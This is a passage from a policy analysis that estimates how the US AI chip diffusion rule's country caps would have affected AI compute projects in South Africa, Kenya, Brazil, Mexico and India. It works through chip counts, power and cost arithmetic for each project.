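By November 2026 Cassava's AI factories were full. An executive at its cloud business told Bannier that they had filled sooner than the company expected. Cassava had also opened a site in a second country, Egypt, as *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in September. The group has identified space for a 20-megawatt AI installation at its Johannesburg data centres and hopes to have 40,000 GPUs across Africa by 2030.

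The Johannesburg site would have used far more of the cap than Cape Town. Twenty megawatts could supply about 9,100 GB300s.

| Order or plan | Chips assumed | Million TPP | Share of one buyer's yearly exemption | Share of South Africa's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratos Lab and partners | 400 B300s | 22 | 83% | 3% |
| Cassava, Cape Town, as installed | 1,984 H200s | 31 | 117% | 4% |
| Cassava, Cape Town, as first planned | 3,000 H200s | 47 | 177% | 6% |
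| Cassava, Johannesburg, 20 megawatts | 9,100 GB300s | 546 | about 2,000% | 69% |

Cape Town and a full Johannesburg site would together have taken 73% of South Africa's cap, leaving little room for other buyers. Chips newer than the GB300 could have used up the rest. This would have mattered only if Cassava had finished the Johannesburg site by the end of 2027.

New funding could also have brought South Africa closer to the cap. Cassava is in talks with investors in the United States and the Middle East to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). A cluster nearly large enough to fill one country's cap cost about that much in 2025. If Cassava raised the full sum and spent it all in South Africa, it would have had good reason to apply for its own allowance as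 a national validated end user (NVEU). However, it is more likely to divide the money among several countries, and the talks may fail.

The 40,000-GPU target is too far in the future to test against a cap that ended in 2027. Chislett said it would take more than 100 megawatts (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). That is more than 2.5 kilowatts per chip, which suggests chips of the B300's generation or later. At the GB300's rating, 40,000 chips would equal about three country caps, but they would be spread over at least five countries.

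Cassava's executives attributed the pace of expansion to customers and infrastructure. Ziaad Suleman, who runs the South African business, told Bannier there was "no point in just having the GPUs" if they did not suit the market, and Chislett stressed the shortage of data-centre capacity. Neither blamed US export controls. Demand exists but starts from a low base. Brainstorm reports that 95% of the members of Zindi, a network of African data scientists, work on laptops without GPUs or use Google's online service.

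### The geothermal project in Kenya

The Kenyan plan started out much larger. In March 2024 G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, agreed with the Kenyan firm EcoCloud to build a one-gigawatt data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce $1 billion digital investment in Kenya*. World Energy reported that the first phase would be 100 megawatts. Microsoft joined in May 2024, shortly after announcing a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and the two companies presented a $1 billion package during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington.

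G42's announcement said that G42 and its partners would build the campus, which would run Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The cloud region would open within 24 months of "the definitive agreements", but the parties signed only a letter of intent that week.

The Kenyan data center did not open in May 2026 as planned. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that construction had not started by September 2025 and that the project was now unlikely to go ahead. Jaiswal (2026) reported for Reuters that a senior official at Kenya's information ministry said in May 2026 that it had "not failed or withdrawn". In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it as suspended. A September headline in Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's "most stalled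 African project".

### Power and payment guarantees

Ruto blames the electricity supply. In November 2025 he told Kenyans living in Qatar that one data centre needed 1,000 megawatts and the whole country had 2,300, according to The Star (2025), a Nairobi newspaper. The Star (2026) reported that in April 2026 he put Kenya's capacity at about 3,000 megawatts and said that turning on the data centre would have meant "switching off half of Kenya".

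Kenya's grid has little spare capacity. Tom's Hardware puts installed capacity at 3,000 to 3,200 megawatts and record demand at 2,444 megawatts. Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* gives a higher peak, above 3,000 megawatts, and reports that Ruto disclosed daily power cuts between 5 pm and 10 pm. But Ruto's comparison uses the project's full gigawatt, while the first phase needed 100 megawatts, about 4% of the lower peak figure. Ruto was also using the project to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme, so he had a reason to emphasise the power shortage.

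Semafor reports that another developer, Airtel Africa's subsidiary Nxtra, went ahead with a smaller project, a 44-megawatt data centre outside Nairobi, and began building it in September 2025. If it held only GB300s, they would exceed Kenya's cap by half, but it is a general-purpose data centre, so much of its power will go to ordinary servers.

The dispute over payment explains the missing first phase better. Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and talks broke down when the government could not promise as much as Microsoft wanted, according to the Bloomberg report that Jaiswal summarises. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* calls this an unusual request for a hyperscaler and attributes it to a local market too small to support a $1 billion site. Semafor's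 sources in the government said the Treasury had not approved the project's funding.

In April 2026 Microsoft announced $329 million for its existing cloud business in South Africa, where private demand is stronger, according to The Next Web. At early 2025 prices, all of that money would buy about 13,000 H100s, a quarter of South Africa's cap. Because Microsoft was a UVEU, its chips would not have counted toward the cap anyway.

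### Whose chips they would have been

The $1 billion budget would have kept the first phase in Kenya under the cap, whoever owned the chips. Spending all of it on H100s at early 2025 prices would have bought 40,000, or 80% of Kenya's cap, with nothing left for a building. At Cassava's price of $60,000 per GPU, which seems to cover more of the real costs, it would have bought fewer than 17,000. The budget also had to cover internet connections, language models and training courses, as well as the many ordinary servers a cloud region needs.

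Ownership would have mattered if the companies had found more money. Filled with GB300s, even the first phase would have been well over Kenya's cap, and the full gigawatt would have been about 35 times the cap.

BIS wrote that the owner of the chips should apply for validated status, even if another company owned the building. Microsoft could therefore have put its own chips in a G42 building as a UVEU, and none of them would have counted towards Kenya's cap. A UVEU could keep at most 7% of its AI computing power in a single country such as Kenya, so Microsoft would have needed about 2.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide to fill 100 megawatts there with GB300s.

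G42's role could have complicated this. According to the announcement, both companies would "design and operate" the cloud region. If G42 had helped run Microsoft's chips, it would probably have needed its own status.

If G42 had owned the chips, it could not have used the universal route, because it is based in the United Arab Emirates, which was in Tier 2. It could have applied to become an NVEU for Kenya, though BIS might have required assurances from a government first. By 2027, NVEU status would have allowed G42 about 320,000 H100-equivalents outside the country cap, enough for 100 megawatts of GB300s but not for a gigawatt. Without that status, its chips would have counted towards Kenya's cap, and a large enough site would have reached the cap.

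The Next Web suggests the project could restart as a smaller site funded mainly by G42, with Microsoft as a tenant. That might solve the financing problem, but under the diffusion rule it could have moved the chips from the easier route to the harder one, depending on whether Microsoft brought its own servers.

Ruto, the unnamed officials and Bloomberg's sources all attributed the delay to electricity or money, and none of them cited the diffusion rule. The rule may have slowed negotiations between January and May 2025, when both companies had to assume they would be subject to it. But the talks continued after the US government dropped the caps, and they still failed over who would pay.

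## Brazil and Mexico: public computing and private campuses

Brazil and Mexico both plan government supercomputers that would have needed a US licence under the diffusion rule, though each would probably have fit under its country's cap. By autumn 2026 neither government had ordered the chips. Brazil also has a private project, Scala's "AI City", that would exceed the cap more than a hundredfold if built in full.

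### The case that export controls were not the bottleneck

In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (October 2025), Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues asked whether Brazil or Mexico could train its own large language model and, if not, what would stop it. They concluded that export controls were "not the bottleneck". They treated the country cap as still in force, although the US government had dropped it in May.

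The study's hypothetical model is the size of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for every token, a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, rounded to 3 × 10^24 in the study. That is about a thirtieth of the level at which the diffusion rule put extra conditions on training closed models.

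Malagon and colleagues costed this run on H100s and on the older, slower A100s, over 90 days and over 150. They divided the total operations by the training time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and 0.552, the share of peak speed they expected to achieve. They then compared each version with three limits:

- 50,000 chips, from the country cap
- 10 megawatts, the most they thought an urban site could draw without a high-voltage connection
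- $52 million, based on one year's investment in a Mexican public internet programme

The H100 versions cost $8 million to $14 million and the A100 versions $19 million to $32 million. The highest power draw was about 1.5 megawatts, so all four versions passed. However, according to the paper, anything above 1 megawatt might need new transformers and permits, which would make the 90-day A100 version harder to build.

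### Checking the arithmetic

The study assigns about 350 H100s to the 150-day run, but its formula gives 350 for 90 days and only 210 for 150. It also reports that longer schedules save energy, but by its own method they save none, because fewer chips run for longer to do the same work.

The costs are also too low. Malagon and colleagues say they added 30% for the rest of the hardware, but their totals match adding 20%. They also assumed a 16% Brazilian import duty, which should have made Brazil clearly more expensive than Mexico, but in their table the 90-day H100 run costs $13.88 million in Brazil and $13.90 million in Mexico. The recalculated costs below apply the study's stated assumptions.

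| Version | Chips | Million TPP | Published cost | Recalculated, Mexico | Recalculated, Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | 5.5 | $13.9 million | $15.1 million | $17.5 million |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | 3.3 | $8.4 million | $9.1 million | $10.5 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | 11.2 | $32.6 million | $35.2 million | $40.9 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,344 | 6.7 | $19.7 million | $21.3 million | $24.7 million |

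The weakest assumption is probably the 0.552, which means that each H100 would sustain 55% of its top 8-bit speed for months. DeepSeek reported that training the real model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same speed at this kind of arithmetic but slower links between chips. That is about 15% of the top 8-bit speed. At DeepSeek's rate, a 90-day run needs about 1,290 chips, nearly four times the study's number. It would cost about $55 million in Mexico, slightly over the study's spending limit, but extending the run to 150 days would reduce the cost to about $33 million. The correction therefore makes the study's advice to train for longer look stronger.

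None of this changes the finding about export controls. If the study had underestimated the number of chips tenfold, the 90-day run would need either 3,500 H100s (7% of the country cap) or 22,400 A100s (14% of the cap, which would have allowed about 158,000 A100s at 4,992 TPP each). Even the cheapest version would cost about $90 million. Every version would therefore exceed the spending limit while using less than a sixth of the cap, and the 90-day A100 version, which would draw about 15 megawatts, would also exceed the power limit.

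Malagon and colleagues could have made the stronger claim that a buyer would not have needed a licence, because all four of their clusters fit within one buyer's yearly low-volume exemption of 26.9 million TPP. But they expected the A100s to come from secondary markets and data-centre liquidations, and the exemption did not cover purchases through distributors. A university buying used A100s from a dealer might therefore have needed a licence, for chips totalling a little over 1% of the cap.

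### What a single training run leaves out

The $52 million spending limit nearly guaranteed this result. At the study's prices, that amount buys about 1,200 H100s in Mexico, while 50,000 would cost about $2.1 billion, so no project within the spending limit could have come close to the export cap.

Malagon and colleagues define demand as the chips needed to train one model once, which is a fair way to assess one public project but a poor way to assess a country. They leave out the failed runs and experiments that come before a successful run, the next model, and the chips needed to serve users. They also leave out any chips that banks, cloud companies and foreign tenants might want.

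A rough calculation suggests that serving users could take up a substantial share of the cap. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 74 billion operations per token for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Suppose 100 million people, a little under half of Brazil's population, each use 10,000 tokens a day. If an H100 runs at a tenth of its top speed on this work, the service needs about 4,300 H100s on average and perhaps 13,000 during the busiest hours. The peak number is 26% of the cap, while the study's largest H100 cluster is less than 1%. AI agents that work on a task for hours use far more tokens than a conversation does, and ten times as much use would put the same service over the cap.

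The study is convincing on whether Brazil or Mexico could have trained a national model under the diffusion rule, but it leaves open whether either country could have run a large AI industry domestically.

### Brazil's supercomputer

Brazil's public plans are larger than the study's hypothetical cluster. The national AI plan (PBIA in Portuguese) provides for R$23 billion of investment through 2028. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) runs Brazil's Santos Dumont supercomputer near Rio de Janeiro. LNCC's *Final Version* (2025) lists among its goals a supercomputer that would rank in the world's top five.

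The part of Brazil's national plan that has been built is an upgrade of the Santos Dumont supercomputer. In July 2025 the French company Atos announced that its subsidiary Eviden had increased the machine's capacity fourfold, using Nvidia, Intel and AMD technology. Atos' *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* (2025) presents the upgrade as the plan's first step.

The larger machine is still at the tender stage. In August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced that the government would spend R$1 billion, about $193 million, on a supercomputer in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte. By then the aim was for it to rank in the world's top ten for AI, according to LatinNews' *Brazil’s gov’t to invest in supercomputer project* (2026). CDO Magazine reported that officials said they expected Nvidia to win, although the tender is open to other makers.

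The tender's technical terms make it possible to estimate the number of chips. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), issued by the foundation that is buying the machine for LNCC, limits the processors, storage and networking to 3 megawatts in total. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 1,360 GB300s, or 82 million TPP. The budget might stretch to more chips, but it must also pay for storage, staff training and five years of support, so power looks like the tighter limit. (It is also hard to see how a 3-megawatt machine could be among the ten most powerful in the world for AI, when private companies run clusters that draw hundreds of megawatts.)

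A machine of that size would have used about 10% of Brazil's cap. It would have needed a licence, because 82 million TPP is three times the yearly exemption for one buyer. A machine with later chips would have used more of the cap, but probably not all of it. With Rubins that drew no more power than GB300s, it would have used at most 35%. A 3-megawatt machine would fill the cap only if its chips had nearly ten times the GB300's TPP per kilowatt.

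FACC postponed the opening of bids for the tender from 8 October to 4 November 2026, then cancelled that session on 29 October without setting a new date. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, expects the choice of supplier to slip into 2027, because bidders must get another 35 working days once FACC republishes the terms. The supplier may then take up to 520 days to deliver, so delivery could come in 2028 or even 2029.

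Inconsistencies in the tender documents have caused the delays. FACC cut the weight of price in the scoring from 30% to 10% and gave 20% to production in Brazil, but left the old formulas in parts of the text (Queiroz, 2026, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*). The documents also give two figures, 5% and 10%, for the performance guarantee the winner must provide. A US licence review of about three months could have run alongside the long delivery period. Brazil now faces a separate US licence requirement, introduced in November 2026, but the tender had stalled before that rule took effect.

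Brazil may also buy a second machine from China. Its science minister, Luciana Santos, said the government had rewritten the national plan to acquire one American and one Chinese supercomputer, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. Chinese chips from a Chinese supplier would not have counted towards Brazil's cap. But buying them might have made it harder for Brazil to agree to the security assurances that could double the cap.

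### Mexico's Coatlicue

Mexico's planned supercomputer, Coatlicue, appears much larger. The government announced it on 26 November 2025. *Comunicado 48/2025* (2025), from Secihti, the country's science ministry, lists 14,480 GPUs and a speed of 314 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Mexico's fastest existing supercomputer runs at 2.3 petaflops, Fortune (2025) reported. Coatlicue's budget is about 6 billion pesos, which SpaceDaily converts to $326.6 million.

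The announcement does not name a chip model. Depending on the model, the official number of chips could amount to less than a third of Mexico's cap or several times the cap. The last column of the table uses a lower count of 4,480 chips, which may be more accurate.

| Chip | TPP per chip | 14,480 chips, million TPP | 14,480 chips, share of cap | 4,480 chips, share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,831 | 229 | 29% | 9% |
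| B200 | about 36,000 | 521 | 66% | 20% |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | 869 | 110% | 34% |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 2,027 to 2,896 | 257% to 367% | 79% to 113% |

The official GPU count is doubtful. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which is advising Mexico, runs MareNostrum 5, a machine with a peak speed of 314 petaflops, about 7,500 computing nodes and 4,480 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation. Coatlicue's announced speed and chassis count match these figures, but its announced GPU count is 14,480, which is 4,480 with an extra 1 at the front. Mexican officials may have used MareNostrum 5 as their model and added a digit by mistake.

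The budget also fits 4,480 GPUs better than 14,480. For 14,480, $326.6 million comes to about $22,600 each, which is less than the early 2025 price of a bare H100, even before servers, cooling or a building. For 4,480, it comes to about $73,000 each, close to what complete clusters have cost elsewhere. This is still an inference, and the government had not changed its figure by September 2026, when Guarneros Olmos (2026) repeated it in *Nvidia toca la puerta de Sheinbaum*.

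Another reason a machine with 14,480 GB300s is unlikely is that Mexico wants Coatlicue partly for weather forecasting, and such scientific programs often need precise 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit capacity from the B300 and GB300 to make room for faster AI work. If the 314 petaflops refers to 64-bit speed, as is usual for supercomputers, 14,480 GB300s would reach only about 20 petaflops.

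Coatlicue's budget sets a rough upper limit on the number of chips it could buy. At the 2025 price of a GB300 cluster, the whole budget would buy about 4,200 chips, or 32% of Mexico's cap. If computing kept getting cheaper by about 27% a year, the same money could buy about 60% of the cap by 2027. Coatlicue would still fit under the cap, but it would leave less for Mexican companies. The versions of Coatlicue in the table that exceed the cap would also exceed its budget.

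Coatlicue would have needed a licence, since even 4,480 H100s is more than twice the number one buyer could get each year without one. It would also have competed for the allowance near the end of the cap's period, because it is due in January 2028 and BIS would probably have licensed its chips in 2027. A delay of a few months could have pushed the application into 2028, for which BIS had set no allocations.

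By October 2026 the government had chosen a site for the Coatlicue supercomputer in the Zacatenco area of Mexico City, but was still studying the soil, obtaining permits and arranging electricity with the state power company, according to Vazquez (2026), in *Coatlicue ya tiene casa*. The official in charge said the site was at the research centre Cinvestav, whereas Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026) had placed it at the National Polytechnic Institute in the same district. Marcio Aguiar, Nvidia's head of enterprise business in Latin America, told Guarneros Olmos that the company was helping to design the supercomputer and that chip orders would follow. The science ministry also signed a memorandum with Nvidia's rival AMD in August, but Vazquez (2026), in *Secihti y AMD firman un acuerdo para desarrollar talento en IA*, describes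 it as an agreement to develop talent.

### Scala's AI City

The private plan in Brazil is much larger. Scala Data Centers, a developer that leases space to other companies, wants to build a campus at Eldorado do Sul, near Porto Alegre in the far south. The finished site would supply 4.75 gigawatts, according to Telco Magazine's *Scala Data Centers’ AI City Secures 5 GW Approval in Brazil*. Filled with GB300s, it would hold more than two million chips, or about 164 times Brazil's cap.

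Only the first phase is planned soon enough to compare with a cap that ended in 2027. Scala plans to invest $500 million in this phase and provide 54 megawatts for computers. That could power about 38,600 H100s, which would use 77% of the cap, or 24,500 GB300s, which would use 186%. These are low estimates, because Scala's figure seems to exclude cooling. The $500 million appears to cover the buildings and power equipment. A cluster of 24,500 GB300s would cost roughly another $1.9 billion at 2025 prices, and the tenants would have to pay most of that.

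In an order of 9 May 2025, Brazil's energy ministry recognised the option that engineers had studied for connecting Scala's site to the national grid (Ministério de Minas e Energia, *Portaria SNTEP/MME Nº 2942*, 2025), but somebody still has to build the connection and pay for it. Data Center Map's directory entry *Scala AI City* still listed the campus as "Planned" in May 2026. Construction of the first phase was due to start later that year, and Scala was courting American and Chinese technology companies, according to PulseAugur's *Brazil courts US, China tech giants for massive AI City*.

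Even if Scala started building promptly, it would probably be too late for the cap to matter. Microsoft began building a data centre at Hortolândia, in São Paulo state, in January 2024 and was in the final stage of construction in March 2026, according to its *Northwest Hortolândia datacenter construction update* (2026). If Scala broke ground in late 2026 and took as long, the first phase would open around the end of 2028, so tenants would have had little reason to order most of their chips before the end of 2027.

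If Scala had moved faster, the effect of the cap would have depended on its tenants. An American hyperscaler with UVEU status could have filled the first phase with GB300s without counting toward the cap if it owned about 1.3 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Microsoft could have equipped Hortolândia in the same way. The 7% limit would have become a problem only as Scala's campus grew. If five hyperscalers had shared the full 4.75 gigawatts equally, each would have needed more than 23 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within the limit.

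Export licenses for Chinese tenants would have faced a presumption of denial, regardless of how much of Brazil's cap remained. The cap would have restricted a Brazilian cloud company the most. To rent the whole first phase and fill it with GB300s, the company would have needed either National Validated End User (NVEU) status or 93% of Brazil's cap if that cap were doubled.

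## India: a public programme under the cap and private plans above it

The 45,081 chips listed by India's government AI programme total about 813 million TPP, slightly more than the country cap of 790 million. They would have used only a third to a half of the cap, because the low-volume exemption and the American cloud companies' separate allowances would have covered most of the rest. Indian companies' orders are much larger. AM Intelligence placed a binding order in August 2026 for chips totalling at least 1.6 times the cap, and Yotta Data Services is arranging an order for more than twelve times the cap.

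India was in Tier 2, and the World Bank classes it as a lower-middle-income country.

### How the government programme grew

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.2 billion and a target of 10,000 GPUs. The government buys few chips itself. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) selects companies that own AI chips, and start-ups, researchers and public agencies rent time on those chips. The companies had to match the lowest price bid for each type of chip, and the government offered to pay up to 40% of the users' costs, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

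This arrangement would have worked well under the diffusion rule, because each supplier would have had its own exemption. A ministry that bought all 10,000 chips itself would have had only one exemption, for about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year.

Ten companies offered 18,693 chips in the first round (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). In March 2025, MeitY told parliament that the number had fallen to 14,517 once suppliers had to accept the lowest prices (*Democratization of AI Infrastructure*, 2025). By 30 May it had recovered to 18,417, and a second round added 15,916, for a total of 34,333 (MeitY, *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025).

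Companies had to submit their second-round bids by 30 April 2025, two weeks before exporters had to start complying with the diffusion rule. The prospect of a cap evidently did not stop them from offering enough to almost double the programme, although an offer committed them to less than a purchase would have.

A third round brought in about 3,850 more chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) put the total at 38,231 in March 2026. The figure of 45,081 comes from an undated table of suppliers, probably from mid-2026, published by IndiaAI, the government body that runs the programme. In February 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 chips, according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*,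 and the bidding round under way in October was for 10,000.

These totals count the chips companies have agreed to provide, and installation has lagged. By mid-2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Two first-round suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacenters, had installed none.

### The programme in TPP

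The official total counts every chip equally, although an Nvidia B200 has nearly 19 times the TPP of an L4, the weakest Nvidia chip on the list. The table below converts IndiaAI's numbers using the manufacturers' peak speeds for dense data.

| Chip | Number | Million TPP | Share of country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 24,412 | 386 | 49% |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 295 | 37% |
| Google Trillium | 5,548 | 81 | 10% |
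| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 | 26 | 3% |
| Older or smaller Nvidia chips, Intel and Amazon chips | 5,705 | 24 | 3% |
| Total | 45,081 | 813 | 103% |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Some suppliers offered slower versions of the H100, so the true total is a little lower and could be just under the cap.

### Which of these chips would have counted

Eight of the fourteen suppliers could each have imported all the chips they offered under one year's exemption of 26.9 million TPP. They include Tata Communications, with 13 million TPP, and Jio, with 17 million. Jio belongs to Reliance, India's largest private conglomerate, so its chips would have used nearly two-thirds of the group's allowance for that year.

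Google Cloud is the provider behind two more suppliers, Ishan Infotech and Sify, whose 9,056 chips total 119 million TPP. If Google owns the chips and had become a universal validated end user (UVEU), none of them would have counted toward India's cap.

That leaves E2E Networks, Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta. E2E and Vensysco could have spread their imports over two years of exemptions, and Locuz over three. Locuz and Vensysco are partners of Amazon's cloud business, which supplied some of the programme's chips through them, according to CIO Insider. Amazon may therefore own some of their Nvidia chips as well.

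Yotta is the only supplier that would certainly have needed a large share of the cap. Its 8,192 H100s, 8,192 B200s and 1,024 smaller chips add up to 431 million TPP, more than half of the programme's total.

Some of Yotta's chips may have arrived too early to count towards the cap. A government official told Agrawal (2025) in February 2025 that suppliers already had more than 10,000 of the first-round chips. But Indian Infrastructure reports that Yotta received 4,296 H100s in early May and expected 2,592 more by 10 July, so it was apparently still waiting for many of its H100s in February.

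It is unclear whether the May delivery would have counted, because it came before exporters needed licences. Patel and colleagues expected all shipments from 13 January onwards to count.

The lower estimate leaves out the May delivery and assumes that every supplier except Yotta stayed within its exemptions, and that Yotta used its own exemption each year. The programme would then have used 282 million TPP, or 36% of the cap. The upper estimate includes the May delivery and assumes that E2E, Locuz and Vensysco each bought all their chips in a single year, on their own account. That brings the total to 418 million TPP, or 53% of the cap.

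The government has also ordered one machine of its own, for a data centre in Delhi. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives its speed as about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 million trillion operations per second. If that speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, the machine has a total of 17.6 million TPP and would have fitted within the exemption.

The next additions could have been harder to fit under the cap. *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reports that Yotta offered 17,000 B300s in the fourth round. Those alone would total 952 million TPP, or 121% of the cap. The government wants only 10,000 chips in its latest round, which would use 71% of the cap if they were all B300s.

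### Yotta and AM Intelligence

Yotta, backed by the property group Hiranandani, has much bigger plans outside the programme. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said it was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 Vera Rubin chips and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). (Vera is the central processor that Nvidia pairs with Rubin.) He expected the Rubins to cost about $7.5 billion with networking, or $150,000 each, and to arrive between March and June 2027.

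The chips are meant for a new 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi. The 50,000 Rubins would probably use all of that power, since 120 megawatts is only 2.4 kilowatts per chip. The 45,000 GB300s would need about 99 megawatts more, so Yotta must either have another site in mind for them or be planning to install them later.

Yotta had already announced more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra chips (the B300 family) in February 2026, for sites in Navi Mumbai and Greater Noida (Dicki, 2026). Those chips may include the 17,000 B300s it offered the government, and they may also be counted in the 45,000 GB300s.

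AM Intelligence's order is smaller but firmer. The company, part of the group that owns the renewable energy producer Greenko, has placed a binding order for 9,000 "Vera Rubin systems", according to Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026). These must be single chips, which would cost about $1.35 billion in total at Yotta's price per chip. Nvidia also sells Rubins in racks of 72, but 9,000 racks would cost nearly $100 billion, and AM Intelligence plans to invest only about $8 billion in total. The company expects delivery in the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System*.

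### Jamnagar and the other private plans

The largest and vaguest Indian plan is Reliance's data-centre campus at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, which the company's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, announced in January 2025. Harithas says the campus was planned at 3 gigawatts with a budget of $20 billion to $30 billion, and that Reliance was expected to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300.

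If filled with GB300s, the campus would hold almost 1.4 million chips, more than 100 times India's cap. Those chips would cost over $100 billion at 2025 prices, so the reported budget must mainly cover buildings and power, or far fewer chips. But Reliance would have reached the cap with a first phase of about 29 megawatts, 1% of the total.

Other companies have announced medium-sized clusters. An Indian infrastructure group plans to install 10,000 B300s for an American company at a 250-megawatt site, according to Darth Sahara's *Индия строит гигантский кластер из 10 000 Nvidia B300* (2026). The chips need only about 22 megawatts, so the site could hold many more. Neysa, a cloud provider, plans to install up to 9,000 GPUs at a new data centre in Noida, near Delhi, and expects the first phase to go live from early 2027, according to Makhana Mornings' *STTGDC's Noida opening puts the next stage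 of AI infrastructure in focus* (2026). The building has 22 megawatts for computers, about what 9,000 B300s would need.

Vyoma.AI, the AI company of the engineering group L&T, signed a multi-year deal in November 2026 for additional B300s in Chennai (India Blooms' *L&T makes big AI push! Vyoma.AI to deploy NVIDIA's powerful B300 GPUs* (2026)). The deal may overlap with the 10,000-chip cluster, so the table leaves it out.

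| Company | Chips | Status | Expected delivery or opening | Million TPP | Multiple of country cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta | 20,000 B300s | Announced, February 2026 | No date | 1,120 | 1.4 |
| Yotta | 45,000 GB300s | Order in progress, August 2026 | March to June 2027 | 2,700 | 3.4 |
| Yotta | 50,000 Rubins | Order in progress, August 2026 | March to June 2027 | 7,000 to 10,000 | 8.9 to 12.7 |
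| AM Intelligence | 9,000 Rubins | Binding order, August 2026 | Early 2027 | 1,260 to 1,800 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Infrastructure group | 10,000 B300s | Announced, August 2026 | No date | 560 | 0.7 |
| Neysa | 9,000, assumed to be B300s | Announced, October 2026 | From early 2027 | 504 | 0.6 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 1.4 million, if all GB300s | Announced, January 2025 | No date | 82,000 | 104 |

None of the chips in this table was known to be running by November 2026. Most of the chips that Indian companies had definitely installed were in the government programme.

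### American cloud companies in India

American hyperscalers might have brought more chips into India than the cap allowed, without those chips counting towards it. Patel and colleagues attributed the rapid growth of India's digital infrastructure largely to these companies. Harithas counted about 3 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity in India and thought the hyperscalers' presence offered the country "some insulation" from the rule.

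The companies do not usually publish chip counts by country, and Google's 9,056 chips in the IndiaAI table are a rare exception. The 7% limit for UVEUs gives an idea of how many chips they could have installed in India. Amazon said in August 2026 that it would install another 2 million high-end Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. If half arrive by the end of 2027, 7% of that half is 70,000 chips. If all were GB300s, that would be more than five times India's cap. This excludes the chips Amazon already had and Microsoft's and Google's allowances.

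The hyperscalers would probably have rented much of this capacity to Indian customers, so an Indian start-up could have had plenty of computing power nearby even after India reached its cap. But an Indian company that wanted to own the chips and compete with Amazon would have been in a much weaker position.

### When India would have reached the cap

The estimates below combine the government programme with the private orders, leaving out the hyperscalers. Both subtract one yearly exemption for each large buyer.

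The low estimate is the lower figure for the programme plus AM Intelligence's binding order, at 140,000 TPP per Rubin. The high estimate is the upper figure for the programme plus every other plan in the table except Jamnagar, assuming they all go ahead by the end of 2027, at 200,000 TPP per Rubin. Yotta's 20,000 B300s arrive in 2026 and count as part of its 45,000 GB300s to avoid double counting. Neither estimate includes Jamnagar because it has no published chip order or delivery date.

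| By the end of | Low, million TPP | Low, share of cap | High, million TPP | High, share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 | 2% | 150 | 19% |
| 2026 | 282 | 36% | 1,538 | 195% |
| 2027 | 1,515 | 192% | 15,800 | 2,000% |

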